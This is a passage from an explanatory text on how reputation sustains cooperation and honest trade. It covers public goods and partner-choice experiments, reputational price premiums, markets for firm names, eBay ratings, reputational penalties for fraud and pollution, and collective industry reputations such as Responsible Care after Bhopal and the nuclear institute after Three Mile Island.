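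Before each round of the first experiment, players chose between a group in which they could build a reputation and a group in which they could also pay to fine each other. In the second experiment, they chose between a group with fines and a group with neither fines nor reputation. In both experiments, 70 percent of players began in the group without fines.

In the first experiment, more and more players then moved to the group that had both. They fined each other two thirds less than players who had only fines. Their fines fell more heavily on free riders, and they contributed more to the pot than any other group. They seem to have refused help in ordinary cases and kept fines for the worst ones.

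Because players chose their own groups, some of the difference may reflect who joined. People who intend to contribute have less to fear from fines, so they may have been more willing to join a group that allowed them. The choice is also a result in itself, because many students preferred to have fines as well as reputation, even though relying on reputation alone would have cost punishers nothing.

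### A sign-up sheet in California

Yoeli and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory. A Californian electricity company wanted households to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when demand was dangerously high. Participants accepted some discomfort to make blackouts less likely for everyone. The researchers invited 2,413 residents of 15 housing associations to sign up on sheets in a shared area, usually next to the mailboxes. Some sheets had spaces for a name and flat number, and others only for a code that hid the resident's identity.

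| Residents | Signed up by code | Signed up by name |
|---|---|---|
| All who received a letter describing a public good | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| – in apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| – in houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| – who owned their home | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| – who rented | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Residents whose letter did not mention a public good | 6.1% | 8.6% |

Asking for names almost tripled participation. A payment of $25, the company's usual incentive, added less than one percentage point. The researchers estimate that the company would have needed to pay $174 to match the effect of asking for names, if the effect of money grows in proportion to the amount. The paper's summary puts the effect of asking for names at more than four times that of the $25 payment, but its results section puts it at more than seven times.

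Names made little difference to renters or to people in houses, which fits the theory. Owners will probably live beside the same neighbours for longer than renters, so their δ is higher, and people in apartment buildings meet their neighbours more often than people in houses do. These groups also differ in other ways, but the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

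The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Yoeli and colleagues argue that names mattered less when the letter didn't present the programme as a public good, because neighbours then had no reason to disapprove of those who stayed out. But people asked to sign by name joined at almost the same rate with either letter. The difference between the letters comes from people asked to sign by code, who joined half as often when the letter appealed to the public good, and it was only marginally significant.

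The study shows that people contribute more when others can see them, but nobody measured whether neighbours later treated participants any better. Of the residents who could have signed by name, 91 percent did not sign.

### Competing to be chosen

In a linked game, rewarding a contributor costs the donor c, but choosing a contributor as a business partner requires no sacrifice, because both partners expect to profit. *Why humans might help strangers* argues that someone who was helpful earlier can recover the cost of helping simply because others choose him for a profitable partnership.

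The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein built a theory of "biological markets" around such choices in the 1990s. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) criticises earlier models of how two animals keep each other honest when they are forced to keep interacting. Hammerstein and Noë write that nobody would try to explain the peacock's tail by locking one peacock and one peahen in a pen, because the tail makes sense only when many males compete and females choose. They consider the evidence in animals weak for cooperation based on repeated games alone and much stronger for partner choice, though they are assessing their own theory.

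The Hawaiian bobtail squid, one of their examples, feeds bacteria whose light hides its silhouette from predators below. Each day it pushes out 90 to 95 percent of them, and it also eliminates bacteria that take the food without producing light. Male long-tailed macaques groom females before mating, and they groom for longer when more adult males are nearby, much as buyers in a market offer more when they have more competitors.

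If others choose the best partner available, a person has to be more generous than their rivals to be chosen. Hammerstein and Noë credit Roberts with the term "competitive altruism" for this attempt to outdo others in generosity. Suppose two people compete for a partnership worth 10 to either of them. The more generous one wins, but neither gets back what they gave. If one rival is equally likely to give any amount from 0 to 10, the other wins with probability x/10 by giving x, so his expected prize is x, the same as the amount he gave. His expected net gain is therefore zero whatever he gives, and the two can both settle into choosing at random. They then give 5 each on average, for a total equal to the value of the partnership.

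This competition can therefore produce much more generosity than the wish to avoid a bad reputation, which gives people no reason to do more than the minimum. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested this in 2007. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes their experiment, in which pairs of adults could each give between 0 and 10 dollars in a joint game. A third person then played another game with one of the two. In some conditions this partner was assigned at random, and in another the newcomer chose. According to *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, people gave more when the newcomer could choose than when others only observed them, and Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts found the same in 2010.

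*Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* did not find this escalation. It suggests that people may compete to be chosen only when being chosen is clearly worth something. In the two earlier studies, the person chosen played a game in which he received new money, whereas in this one he entered a trust game in which his new partner could send him nothing.

Partner choice can also make reputations more accurate. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, participants alternated between public goods games and rounds of gossip. They contributed more when others could select them, and contributors sent more honest messages than non-contributors. Competing to be selected could also tempt people to slander their rivals, so the result may not hold where competition is fiercer.

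David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis studied larger groups in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011). Each participant had several neighbours in a network and chose each round whether to help all of them or none. Cooperation declined when the network was fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled it every round, and when participants could rarely change their links. It stayed high when they could change links often, because they cut links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. Cutting a link let them reject one defector without withholding help from their other neighbours.

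### What partner choice needs

Partner choice works only if people have other partners available, can switch at low cost, and can see how others behave. In the four-player game, a contributor in a group with one permanent free rider earns 12 tokens per round, and he would earn 16 in a group where everyone contributes. If such a group exists and will take him, he gains 4 tokens per round by moving, or 4/(1 − δ) in total. He would therefore pay up to 40 tokens to move at δ = 0.9, but only up to 10 at δ = 0.6. If moving costs more than that, or if every other group also has a free rider, he stays and the free rider keeps earning 22 tokens per round.

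Making it easier to switch groups can also make free riding more profitable if groups don't get better records of past behavior. A free rider whose record is unknown can exploit one group, earn 22, and leave to earn another 22 in the next. If his record follows him and the good groups turn him away, he earns 22 once and 10 from then on.

The option to leave helps a little even when everyone is anonymous. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck offered 280 biology students a small fixed payment for staying out of a public goods game. When many stay out, the groups that still play are small, and contributing can be profitable. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by 3.6, for example, each euro returns 0.60 to its contributor in a group of six but 1.20 in a group of three. Cooperation then attracts more players, the groups grow, and free riding again earns more than contributing. The students went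 through such cycles, so cooperation was not steady, but contributions persisted at a substantial average level.

### When nobody can afford to refuse

The Shunners in Panchanathan and Boyd's model refuse free riders willingly because each refusal saves them money. But refusing can cost them money if the free rider has something to offer. Suppose one of the four players is so skilled that his presence raises the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.4, even when he keeps his own tokens. The three contributors then earn 18 tokens each with him and 16 without him. He earns 28, and they know he is cheating, but excluding him would cost each of them 2 tokens per round. The second-order free rider problem returns, as it does when a cheat is the cheapest supplier or the richest customer.

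Scarcity has the same effect. The male macaques groom for longer when they have many rivals, so the more numerous side of a market has to compete, while the scarce side can offer less and still find partners. Customers with only a handful of suppliers, such as users of the most advanced AI, may have to deal with one that has a poor record.

Mutual dependence can replace the choice of partners. Hammerstein and Noë describe acacia trees that house and feed ants in return for protection against plant-eating animals. The ants can no longer digest ordinary sugar and rely on the tree's special nectar, and the tree no longer makes the chemical defences that related species use. Neither can easily leave, but each does badly if the other does. A firm that its customers cannot replace may depend less on their welfare than the ants and trees depend on each other's.

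### Generosity for show

Competition for a good reputation rewards what others notice, which may not be what helps them most. The Hamburg researchers tested this with 72 students, who could give money to each other and, in view of the group, to the children's charity UNICEF. Each group had six students and a stooge who either always or never gave to UNICEF. On average, the other players gave 12.80 marks more to the stooges who always donated than to those who never did.

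After the game, the students held an unannounced vote for a representative on the student council. Those who had given more to UNICEF received more votes. Generosity towards fellow players had no significant effect of its own, even though those players were the voters. They apparently valued giving to a visible good cause more than help they had received themselves.

The donors still lost money, because each mark a stooge gave to UNICEF brought back only 0.33 marks from the other players. A selfish player would have done better to keep the money unless he valued the votes. This cost makes a donation informative, because someone who cares only about money has little reason to make one. If a cheaper gesture impressed people just as much, selfish players would use it too. The researchers had picked UNICEF because everyone trusted it, and they warned that cheats could exploit the respect people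 give to donors.

A display can also be a sincere sacrifice and still be useless to the group. In the contest for a partnership worth 10, the two rivals give up 10 between them, whatever it goes towards. The group benefits if they put it into a common pot. But if they spend it on something like a peacock's tail, they use up the value of the partnership and nobody else gains. A community that wants to benefit from competitive altruism therefore has to choose carefully which kinds of generosity it makes visible.

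### When nobody is watching

In the last four rounds of Milinski and colleagues' experiment, all 19 groups played only the public goods game. The experimenters told about half of the groups that no more giving rounds would follow, and contributions in these groups fell. The other groups, which were not told this, kept contributing even though they played no giving rounds either. The prospect of needing a good reputation was enough to sustain their contributions for at least four rounds.

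In *Strategic investment in reputation*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) then gave each player two names. Donors in the giving rounds could see what a player had done under the first name but not under the second. People changed their strategy in the public goods game depending on which name they were using, so the same person could be generous under the first name in one round and selfish under the second in the next.

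A linked game can therefore fail if it covers only part of what people do, like the harbour log that misses fish landed elsewhere at night. Inspecting the harbour more often would not change this, but occasional checks at unpredictable places might, since the students kept contributing when they merely thought their reputation could matter again.

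## Reputation as an asset with a price

A business can keep its name for decades, unlike the students in these experiments, who gave up their pseudonyms when they went home. It can charge more because of that name and sell it when the owner retires. Economists therefore treat a good name as capital, which takes investment to build and then earns a return. Adam Smith noticed part of this in 1776, when he wrote that goldsmiths earn more than other workers of equal or greater skill because customers trust them with precious metals.

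### The premium that keeps a seller honest

Suppose a good pair of boots costs a bootmaker 60 euros to make. A poor pair costs 20 and looks the same in the shop, but it falls apart within a year, and then every customer in town hears about it. If competition pushes the price of good boots down to 60, an honest bootmaker earns nothing on them. He can gain 40 euros a pair by selling poor boots at the same price, and the customers he loses would have brought him no profit.

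Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, concluded from this that a seller who charges only what good quality costs will always cheat, even if all customers instantly share what they know. Customers who realise this pay no more than 20, so nobody makes good boots, although many people would pay 60 for them.

The price has to be high enough that the bootmaker would miss his customers. If he sells honestly at a price p, he earns p − 60 per pair every year, which is worth (p − 60)/(1 − δ) in total. If he cheats, he earns p − 20 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is at least as profitable when

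(p − 60)/(1 − δ) ≥ p − 20, or p ≥ 60 + 40(1 − δ)/δ.

With δ at 0.8, the lowest such price is 70 euros. An honest bootmaker then earns 10 euros per pair each year, which is the reputational premium. Those earnings are worth 50 euros in total, the same amount a cheat earns all at once. At a price of 65, honest trade would be worth only 25 and cheating 45.

Competition doesn't eliminate this premium, as Shapiro (1980) explains in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Customers have no reason to trust a new bootmaker, so he can charge only 20 euros a pair in his first year. If he makes good boots, he loses 40 euros a pair. From the second year he earns the premium of 10 euros, and at δ = 0.8 these later profits are worth exactly 40 euros to him when he starts. The premium is therefore a return on what he spent building his name, and he ends up no better off than if he had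 stayed out of the trade. Newcomers must start at this low price, because otherwise people could enter, sell poor boots for a year and leave with a profit.

A firm can also invest in its reputation by buying things that would be worthless if it closed. Klein and Leffler use this to explain why advertising and expensive shopfronts can reassure customers even if they give no information about the product. A bootmaker who has spent heavily on his sign can recover the money only through years of trade, whereas if he had spent it on a delivery van, he could sell the van and leave.

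### Slow detection and minimum standards

Shapiro's formulas also cover markets in which customers take longer to discover poor quality, or sometimes miss it. Applied to the bootmaker, they give these prices:

| Situation | Lowest price that keeps him honest |
|---|---|
| Customers always find out after one year, δ = 0.8 | €70.00 |
| The same, but δ = 0.9 | €64.44 |
| Customers find out after two years | €82.50 |
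| Each year, customers have a 50% chance of finding out | €80.00 |
| Customers always find out after one year, but the law bans boots that cost less than €40 to make | €65.00 |

The premium more than doubles if defects take two years to appear, because a seller who cheats can collect the high price twice. Shapiro mentions that customers may be unable to judge safety features even after buying a product. If accidents are rare, a seller could therefore skimp on safety for years, and only a large premium would deter him.

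The last row shows how a legal minimum standard can help reputation work. The standard halves what a cheat saves on each pair, so customers pay a smaller premium for good boots. But people who wanted the cheapest boots can no longer buy them, and established bootmakers lose too, because the value of a good name falls from 50 euros to 25 for each pair sold per year.

Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm that cheats cannot return under another name, which is unrealistic in some trades. According to figures cited in *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics*, about 8 percent of residential plumbing firms in Illinois changed their names within one year, compared with about 0.5 percent of listed American companies in an average year. Some of the plumbing firms may have had innocent reasons, but a firm that can easily drop a bad name has less to lose by cheating.

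A cheat can also gain more by increasing output just before customers find out. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at a real interest rate of 5 percent, some premium can still keep a firm honest unless cheating would let it increase its output by more than 20 times its honest sales, which few bootmakers could do.

### Selling a good name

No premium can keep a bootmaker honest in his last year of work if his reputation becomes worthless when he retires. He saves 40 euros a pair by cheating and has no future customers to lose. If customers know when he will retire, they stop trusting him that year, and honesty can then break down in the year before, and so on back to the start, as it does in a donation game with a known last round.

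The economist David Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, proposed that a firm's reputation belongs to the firm rather than to the person who runs it. Each owner may be in business only briefly, but the firm's name and record pass to the next owner. Customers trust the firm as long as its record is clean. Even an owner who plans to leave therefore has a reason to keep the record clean, since nobody will pay much for a name that customers avoid.

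If the bootmaker is honest in his last year, he can sell his name the next year for up to 50 euros per yearly pair, which is what the premium is worth to the buyer. At δ = 0.8, 50 euros next year is worth 40 today, exactly what he would save by cheating. If he gets the full price, he has the same incentive to be honest as an owner with decades ahead of him. Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, found the same in a fuller model and called the incentives "ageless".

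But the next owner may not be honest. A buyer who plans to make good boots expects to earn 50 from the name over time. A buyer who plans to sell poor boots for 70 and then disappear also expects 50, so he can bid just as much. If customers don't notice the sale, they pay the new owner a price based on the old owner's good work until the boots fall apart.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied sellers who differ in ability and proved that good sellers are never the only ones who buy good names. If they were, customers would trust these names completely and pay high prices to the sellers who held them. Worse sellers, who are unlikely to earn a good name themselves, would then want to buy one.

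In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (1998), the economists George Mailath and Larry Samuelson asked which firms would buy which names. In their model, competent firms can choose to produce high quality, while inept firms can produce only low quality. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average name and build it up. Inept firms buy either excellent names, which they run down, or poor ones.

Good work changes customers' opinions most when they are unsure. Suppose a competent firm satisfies a customer 90 percent of the time and an inept one 30 percent. If customers think a firm is equally likely to be either, one good result raises their confidence that it is competent from 50 to 75 percent. If they are already 95 percent confident, it raises it only to about 98 percent. A competent firm would pay a high price for a name that customers already trust this much and have little left to gain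 from its skill, while an inept firm can profit from the name until it has disappointed enough customers.

Economists disagree about whether customers benefit when owners can sell their business names, and whether customers should know about the sales. According to *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, the trade in names can collapse if changes of ownership become public, and some owners then lose their reason to work hard. Keeping sales secret may therefore benefit customers overall, even though it misleads some of them.

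Other models lead to different conclusions. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) found that customers can reasonably keep trusting a firm after a sale they know about, if they expect the new owner to be good as well. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, found that competent firms can set themselves apart by buying good names in sales that customers can see. But Filipovich (2000) studied several economies in which trade in names did not improve quality and sometimes made it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that good sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that the trade reduces what their reputations earn while they are working.

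These results are all theoretical and depend on what customers see and what they expect of new owners. They don't support a general rule that firms should be able to hide a sale. The argument for secrecy is weakest where one bad year under a new owner could do serious harm, because customers learn about the sale only from the damage.

### Why reputations fade

The premium makes honesty profitable only if customers believe the seller is honest. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives an example of a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each new customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. When the customer buys the expensive product, the firm earns 2 with high effort and 3 with low effort. If the customer buys the cheap product, the firm earns 1 with low effort.

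When customers can see all past effort and δ is at least one half, the firm can work hard forever and earn 2 each time. But it can also slack forever while every customer buys the cheap product. Like the record in the donation game, the firm's record makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The bad outcome can be removed if customers think there is some chance, however small, that the firm is one that always works hard. An ordinary firm can then work hard until customers treat it as that kind of firm. In the simplest version of the model, this guarantees it an average payoff of at least 2δ, or 1.8 at δ = 0.9. Reputation therefore not only makes cooperation possible but also lets a patient firm bring it about without waiting for customers to change their expectations.

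Reputation becomes a weaker incentive over time if customers see results but not effort. Suppose a cook serves a good meal 90 percent of the time when he tries and 50 percent of the time when he doesn't. If customers are 99 percent sure that he always tries, one bad meal lowers their confidence only to about 95 percent, because they mostly blame bad luck. If they were only 50 percent sure, it would fall to 17 percent. A cook with an excellent reputation can therefore slack occasionally without hurting it much. But if he does, the bad meals add up, and customers eventually learn that he is an ordinary cook who tries only when it benefits him.

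Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under such conditions nobody can permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be credible if customers knew whom they were dealing with. The ordinary cook may still work hard after losing that reputation, because customers would punish a run of bad meals by buying the cheap menu for a while. But they will sometimes punish him for bad luck, and he can no longer profit from their belief that he is incapable of slacking. By Mailath's formula, the restaurant can then average at most 1.75, compared with nearly 2 for a patient firm at the start.

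A reputation may last longer if customers never finish learning about the firm behind it. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, firms sometimes leave and a competent or inept newcomer takes over the name. This turnover misleads customers, but it can also give competent owners a reason to keep working hard, because they always have to show that they are not inept.

### What buyers pay for a good name

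Measuring the value of a good reputation is difficult because trusted sellers may also sell better goods. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having an established seller of vintage postcards sell matched lots under both his usual name, which had a long record of positive feedback, and newly created names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more for the lots sold under his usual name. In a second experiment, one or two negative comments on a new seller's record made no measurable difference.

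The gap is much smaller than in the bootmaker example, where a newcomer has to sell at 20 and an established seller charges 70. Customers there assume that any newcomer would cheat, whereas most eBay buyers probably expect even a new seller to send the postcards, and they lose little if he doesn't. The experiment also involved only one seller and cheap goods, so we can't infer from it how much a good name is worth when selling a second-hand car.

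In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time. A typical seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first but had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than they had on average until then.

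This pattern fits the theory. A seller whose reputation has already lost much of its value has less reason to protect it, and one who intends to leave has almost none. But the negative ratings were not randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible. For example, a seller might fall ill and then ship late, lose sales and close his account. The ratings may also be unreliable, since sellers can fake them and buyers often hesitate to complain.

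Buyers on eBay can also appeal to the platform, their bank or a court. Wojtek Przepiorka, Lukas Norbutas and Rense Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, studied Silk Road, an anonymous online market for illegal drugs, where a cheated buyer could not go to the police. Sellers with better ratings could charge higher prices and sold more, so a reputational premium can arise without legal enforcement. Ratings were not the only reason for sellers to be honest, however, because Silk Road could hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrived.

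### Cheated customers and harmed outsiders

All these premiums depend on customers who fear being cheated themselves. Suppose the bootmaker treats his leather with chemicals, and disposing of the waste safely costs him 5 euros a pair. If he pours it into the river, he saves 5 euros and does 15 euros' worth of damage to people downstream. The boots are as good as before, and if he cuts his price from 70 to 68 euros, his customers gain from the pollution.

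People downstream who never bought his boots can't punish him by taking their business elsewhere. His customers could switch to a competitor, but they would pay 2 euros more for each pair. Each of them would prefer that the others did so, which is the second-order free rider problem again.

Researchers have looked for this difference in share prices. They measure how much market value a company loses when the public learns of an offence, after allowing for movements in the whole market, and subtract the fines, damages and other legal costs. If a company loses 50 million dollars in value and expects to pay 10 million in legal costs, the remaining 40 million is its reputational penalty. This is investors' estimate of what the company will lose because customers leave, suppliers demand better terms or lenders charge more. For accounting fraud, researchers must also subtract how much the false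 accounts had inflated the company's market value.

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, 1993) applied this approach to companies accused or convicted of fraud. The companies lost significant market value, and most of the loss was reputational, with legal penalties explaining only a small part. The victims of these frauds included the companies' own customers and other trading partners, who had good reason to be more careful in future.

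Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) then studied companies that had broken environmental laws, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. These companies' shares also fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties would cost, and companies with larger legal penalties lost more. This left little sign of a reputational penalty, so customers and suppliers apparently had not punished the polluters.

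The two studies cover different offences and different companies, so the contrast between them is not a controlled comparison. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, 2017) compared both kinds of harm within one country and industry. British financial regulators normally announced a case only once they had completed it, so investors learned of the offence and the fine together. Companies that had harmed customers or investors suffered reputational losses almost nine times as large as their fines. Those that had harmed third parties suffered no such loss.

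Investors are trading partners too, because they supply a company with money and can demand a higher return if they stop trusting it. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that faced enforcement action for misreporting their finances. The reputational penalty was more than seven times as large as all legal penalties combined.

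Caroline Flammer's *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (2013) gives some reason to expect the gap to narrow. She examined environmental news about American companies from 1980 to 2009. Share prices fell after reports of harmful conduct and rose after reports of responsible conduct, and the reaction to harmful conduct grew stronger over time. Customers and employees may have come to care more about the environment, but investors may also have expected larger fines and stricter rules. The fall in a share price alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

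People sometimes reward kindness to outsiders at their own expense, as the Hamburg students did when they gave more to players who had donated to UNICEF. Whether a company's customers do the same depends on what they want from it. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) list how strongly demand responds to reputation as one of four factors that decide how well reputation works, along with buyers' uncertainty about the seller, how quickly they learn, and the seller's δ. They also advise researchers to ask what a reputation is for. A company can be known both for excellent products and for treating the river terribly, and only its reputation for products may affect its sales.

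Harming outsiders can still lose a company business if customers suspect that it may harm them too. A bootmaker who secretly dumps chemicals might also be skimping on the stitching. Customers have less reason to suspect this if they can inspect the stitching, or if they know that he pollutes because it is cheaper and makes good boots because they would leave if he didn't. In that case, better information about the pollution would not change what they buy. A fine of more than 5 euros a pair, imposed whenever he dumped the waste, would give him a reason to stop even if none of his customers cared about the river.

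## Reputations shared by a group or an industry

The bootmaker had a reason to be honest because customers knew whose boots had fallen apart. Now suppose ten bootmakers stamp their boots with the same town mark, and customers can't tell who made which pair. They share a collective reputation, so one member's conduct changes how customers treat all of them. At a price of 70 euros and δ = 0.8, a bootmaker working under his own name gained 40 euros a pair by cheating and lost future profits worth 40. If his poor boots reduce the town mark's value by a tenth, he still gains 40 but loses only 4, while the other nine lose 36 between them. For the mark alone to keep him honest, the premium would have to be ten times as large, raising the price to 160 euros.

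When companies share a reputation, each can damage it at the expense of the rest, just as each boat can overfish a shared fishery. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons" in 2002. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King add that companies can also share penalties. For example, the American government could not find out which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

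Barnett and King cite several studies of how far such damage spreads. When one drug company recalled a product, shares in 50 of its rivals fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company at fault. A recall should also send customers to competitors, so investors must have expected the shared damage to outweigh the new business.

Sometimes the worst member determines the whole group's reputation. According to *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, this is increasingly true of industries. Careful companies then gain little by becoming more careful. If each of an industry's 180 companies has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance that none of them has one that year is only 16 percent.

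A shared name can also have advantages. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) compares two firms that sell under one brand with two that sell under separate brands. In the long run, each firm under the shared brand is tempted to rely on the other's investment in quality, but in the short run, sharing a brand makes each firm less tempted to cut quality and live off a good reputation. Which effect is stronger depends on what customers believe at the start and how much they learn from each purchase.

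### How newcomers inherit a bad name

Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, asks why corruption can outlast the people who started it. In his model, each supplier meets a new customer every year. The customer can trust the supplier with a valuable job or give him a safer one, in which cheating does less harm. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever benefits them most. The customer may discover that a supplier has cheated before, but doesn't know how long the supplier has been in the trade. A customer who discovers no past cheating has to judge the supplier partly by the group.

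Suppose 40 percent of suppliers are honest, 10 percent always cheat and 50 percent are opportunists. Each year a tenth of all suppliers leave, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace them. If a supplier has cheated before, each customer has a 50 percent chance of finding out. A customer offers the valuable job only if he is at least 80 percent sure that the supplier will be honest. If the opportunists behave honestly, there is a 94 percent chance that a supplier with no known offences will be honest, so customers offer him the job. If the opportunists cheat, the chance is only 55 percent, which is too low for customers to offer it.

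Both situations can last. Suppose a trusted supplier earns 10 more per year than one who isn't trusted, cheating brings in 3, and δ is 0.8 after allowing for the chance of leaving the trade. In the honest group, an opportunist who cheats has a 50 percent chance of losing the 10 next year. The expected loss is worth 4 today, more than the 3 he would gain, so he stays honest. In the corrupt group, a clean record earns him nothing extra, so he takes the 3.

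Now suppose the honest group has one year of exceptional temptation, in which all the opportunists cheat. They keep cheating afterwards because their records already include an offence, and another makes discovery no more likely. Customers can't tell newcomers from these older suppliers, so even if every new opportunist were honest, customers would not regain enough confidence until the eighth year, when enough of the older suppliers had left.

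A newcomer in the first year would therefore gain nothing from honesty for seven years. Cheating during those years is worth 11.9 to him, and the later trust he would risk is worth only 5.2. So he cheats, and the next year's newcomers face the same wait. The group stays corrupt even after everyone who took part in the original scandal has gone. In the version published three years later, Tirole (1996) stresses that such stereotypes can come from a group's history even when its members have no trait in common.

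A crackdown that makes cheating unprofitable for one year changes nothing in this example, because newcomers still face too long a wait when it ends. It would have to last at least three years before honesty could be profitable again. Tirole warns that he has no general proof that corruption spreads more easily than it recedes. His model suggests that letting customers see when each supplier joined could also help, because those who arrived after the scandal could then earn trust on their own records.

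### Standing apart or policing one another

Good members of a group with a bad name can try to set themselves apart, for example with a certificate. Barnett and King list three requirements for this. Joining must leave poor performers worse off but good performers better off. Someone credible must check that members follow the rules. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, which is not possible for people who buy nothing from them, like those downstream of the bootmaker.

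Alternatively, members can police one another. A car buyer doesn't know who fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer may know and can dismiss a careless worker. Tirole uses this example to explain how a firm can keep a good reputation even though its customers never learn what any one employee did. Independent companies can't dismiss each other, but *Sustaining Group Reputation* describes how, unlike a lone trader, they can share information about members and punish them from within the group. The American chemical and nuclear industries each tried this after a disaster, with very different powers.

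### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King studied how the disaster changed investors' reactions to smaller accidents. They tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. In the five years after Bhopal, it reduced them by about 1.1 percent.

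The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), its members hoped to improve the industry's reputation by voluntarily addressing environmental and safety concerns. They had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and relations with people living near their plants.

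King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the rules committed companies to very little. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but the rules didn't say by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for breaking the rules.

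King and Lenox compared emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for the toxicity of each chemical, the size of the plant and what it made. When the programme began, its members were dirtier than similar companies outside it, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. The results are therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

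Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during this period, so a member could report impressive progress while falling behind its competitors. King and Lenox warn that a programme like this can work as a "smoke screen", because membership makes companies look alike and lets a poor performer point to it as proof of good intentions.

But the programme seems to have protected the shared reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, accidents had a negligible effect on other companies' share prices. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which now did less harm to everyone else. When an accident happened elsewhere, members were no better protected than non-members, so membership had not set them apart in investors' eyes. Barnett and King think that plant tours, meetings with local officials and quick information after accidents reassured the public,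 although they did not measure this. They looked for signs that fading memories of Bhopal explained the change and found none.

Later research suggests the programme did more than improve the industry's image. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the years 1988 to 2001 with methods designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they found that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds.

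If both results are right, members improved the conduct most likely to damage their shared reputation. An explosion makes the news and frightens people who live near other plants, but ordinary emissions seldom do. Share prices may then have stopped reacting partly because members' plants were safer. The evidence is still disputed. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), some economists consider voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, and others consider them useless or even harmful.

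Free riding was a problem too, since the programme protected companies that never joined. Large companies had a reason to take part anyway, because they had the most to lose from a bad industry reputation. Chemical companies also buy a great deal from each other, so a large customer could use its business with suppliers to press them to join, much as the Shunners withheld help from people who had not contributed to a group project.

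Reassuring the public can also weaken the incentive to police other companies. A company that loses 1.1 percent of its value when another company has an accident has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. If good public relations prevent that loss, the company no longer has that reason, even if the plants are no safer. The programme later became stricter and, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, has required all members to obtain independent certification since 2005.

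### The nuclear institute after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at all their plants. Its founding chairman said the companies had realised that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", because an event at any plant would affect all the others.

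*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the institute works. It sends a team to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who know what a badly run control room looks like and where problems are likely to be hidden. The institute then rates the plant. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the heads of all the companies at a private meeting, where everyone can see whose plant is endangering the rest.

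Poor ratings can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the companies' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets them. This gives the company an immediate reason to improve a badly run plant, even if the plant never has an accident. The company responsible pays the higher premium, whereas a loss of public confidence would hurt all the companies.

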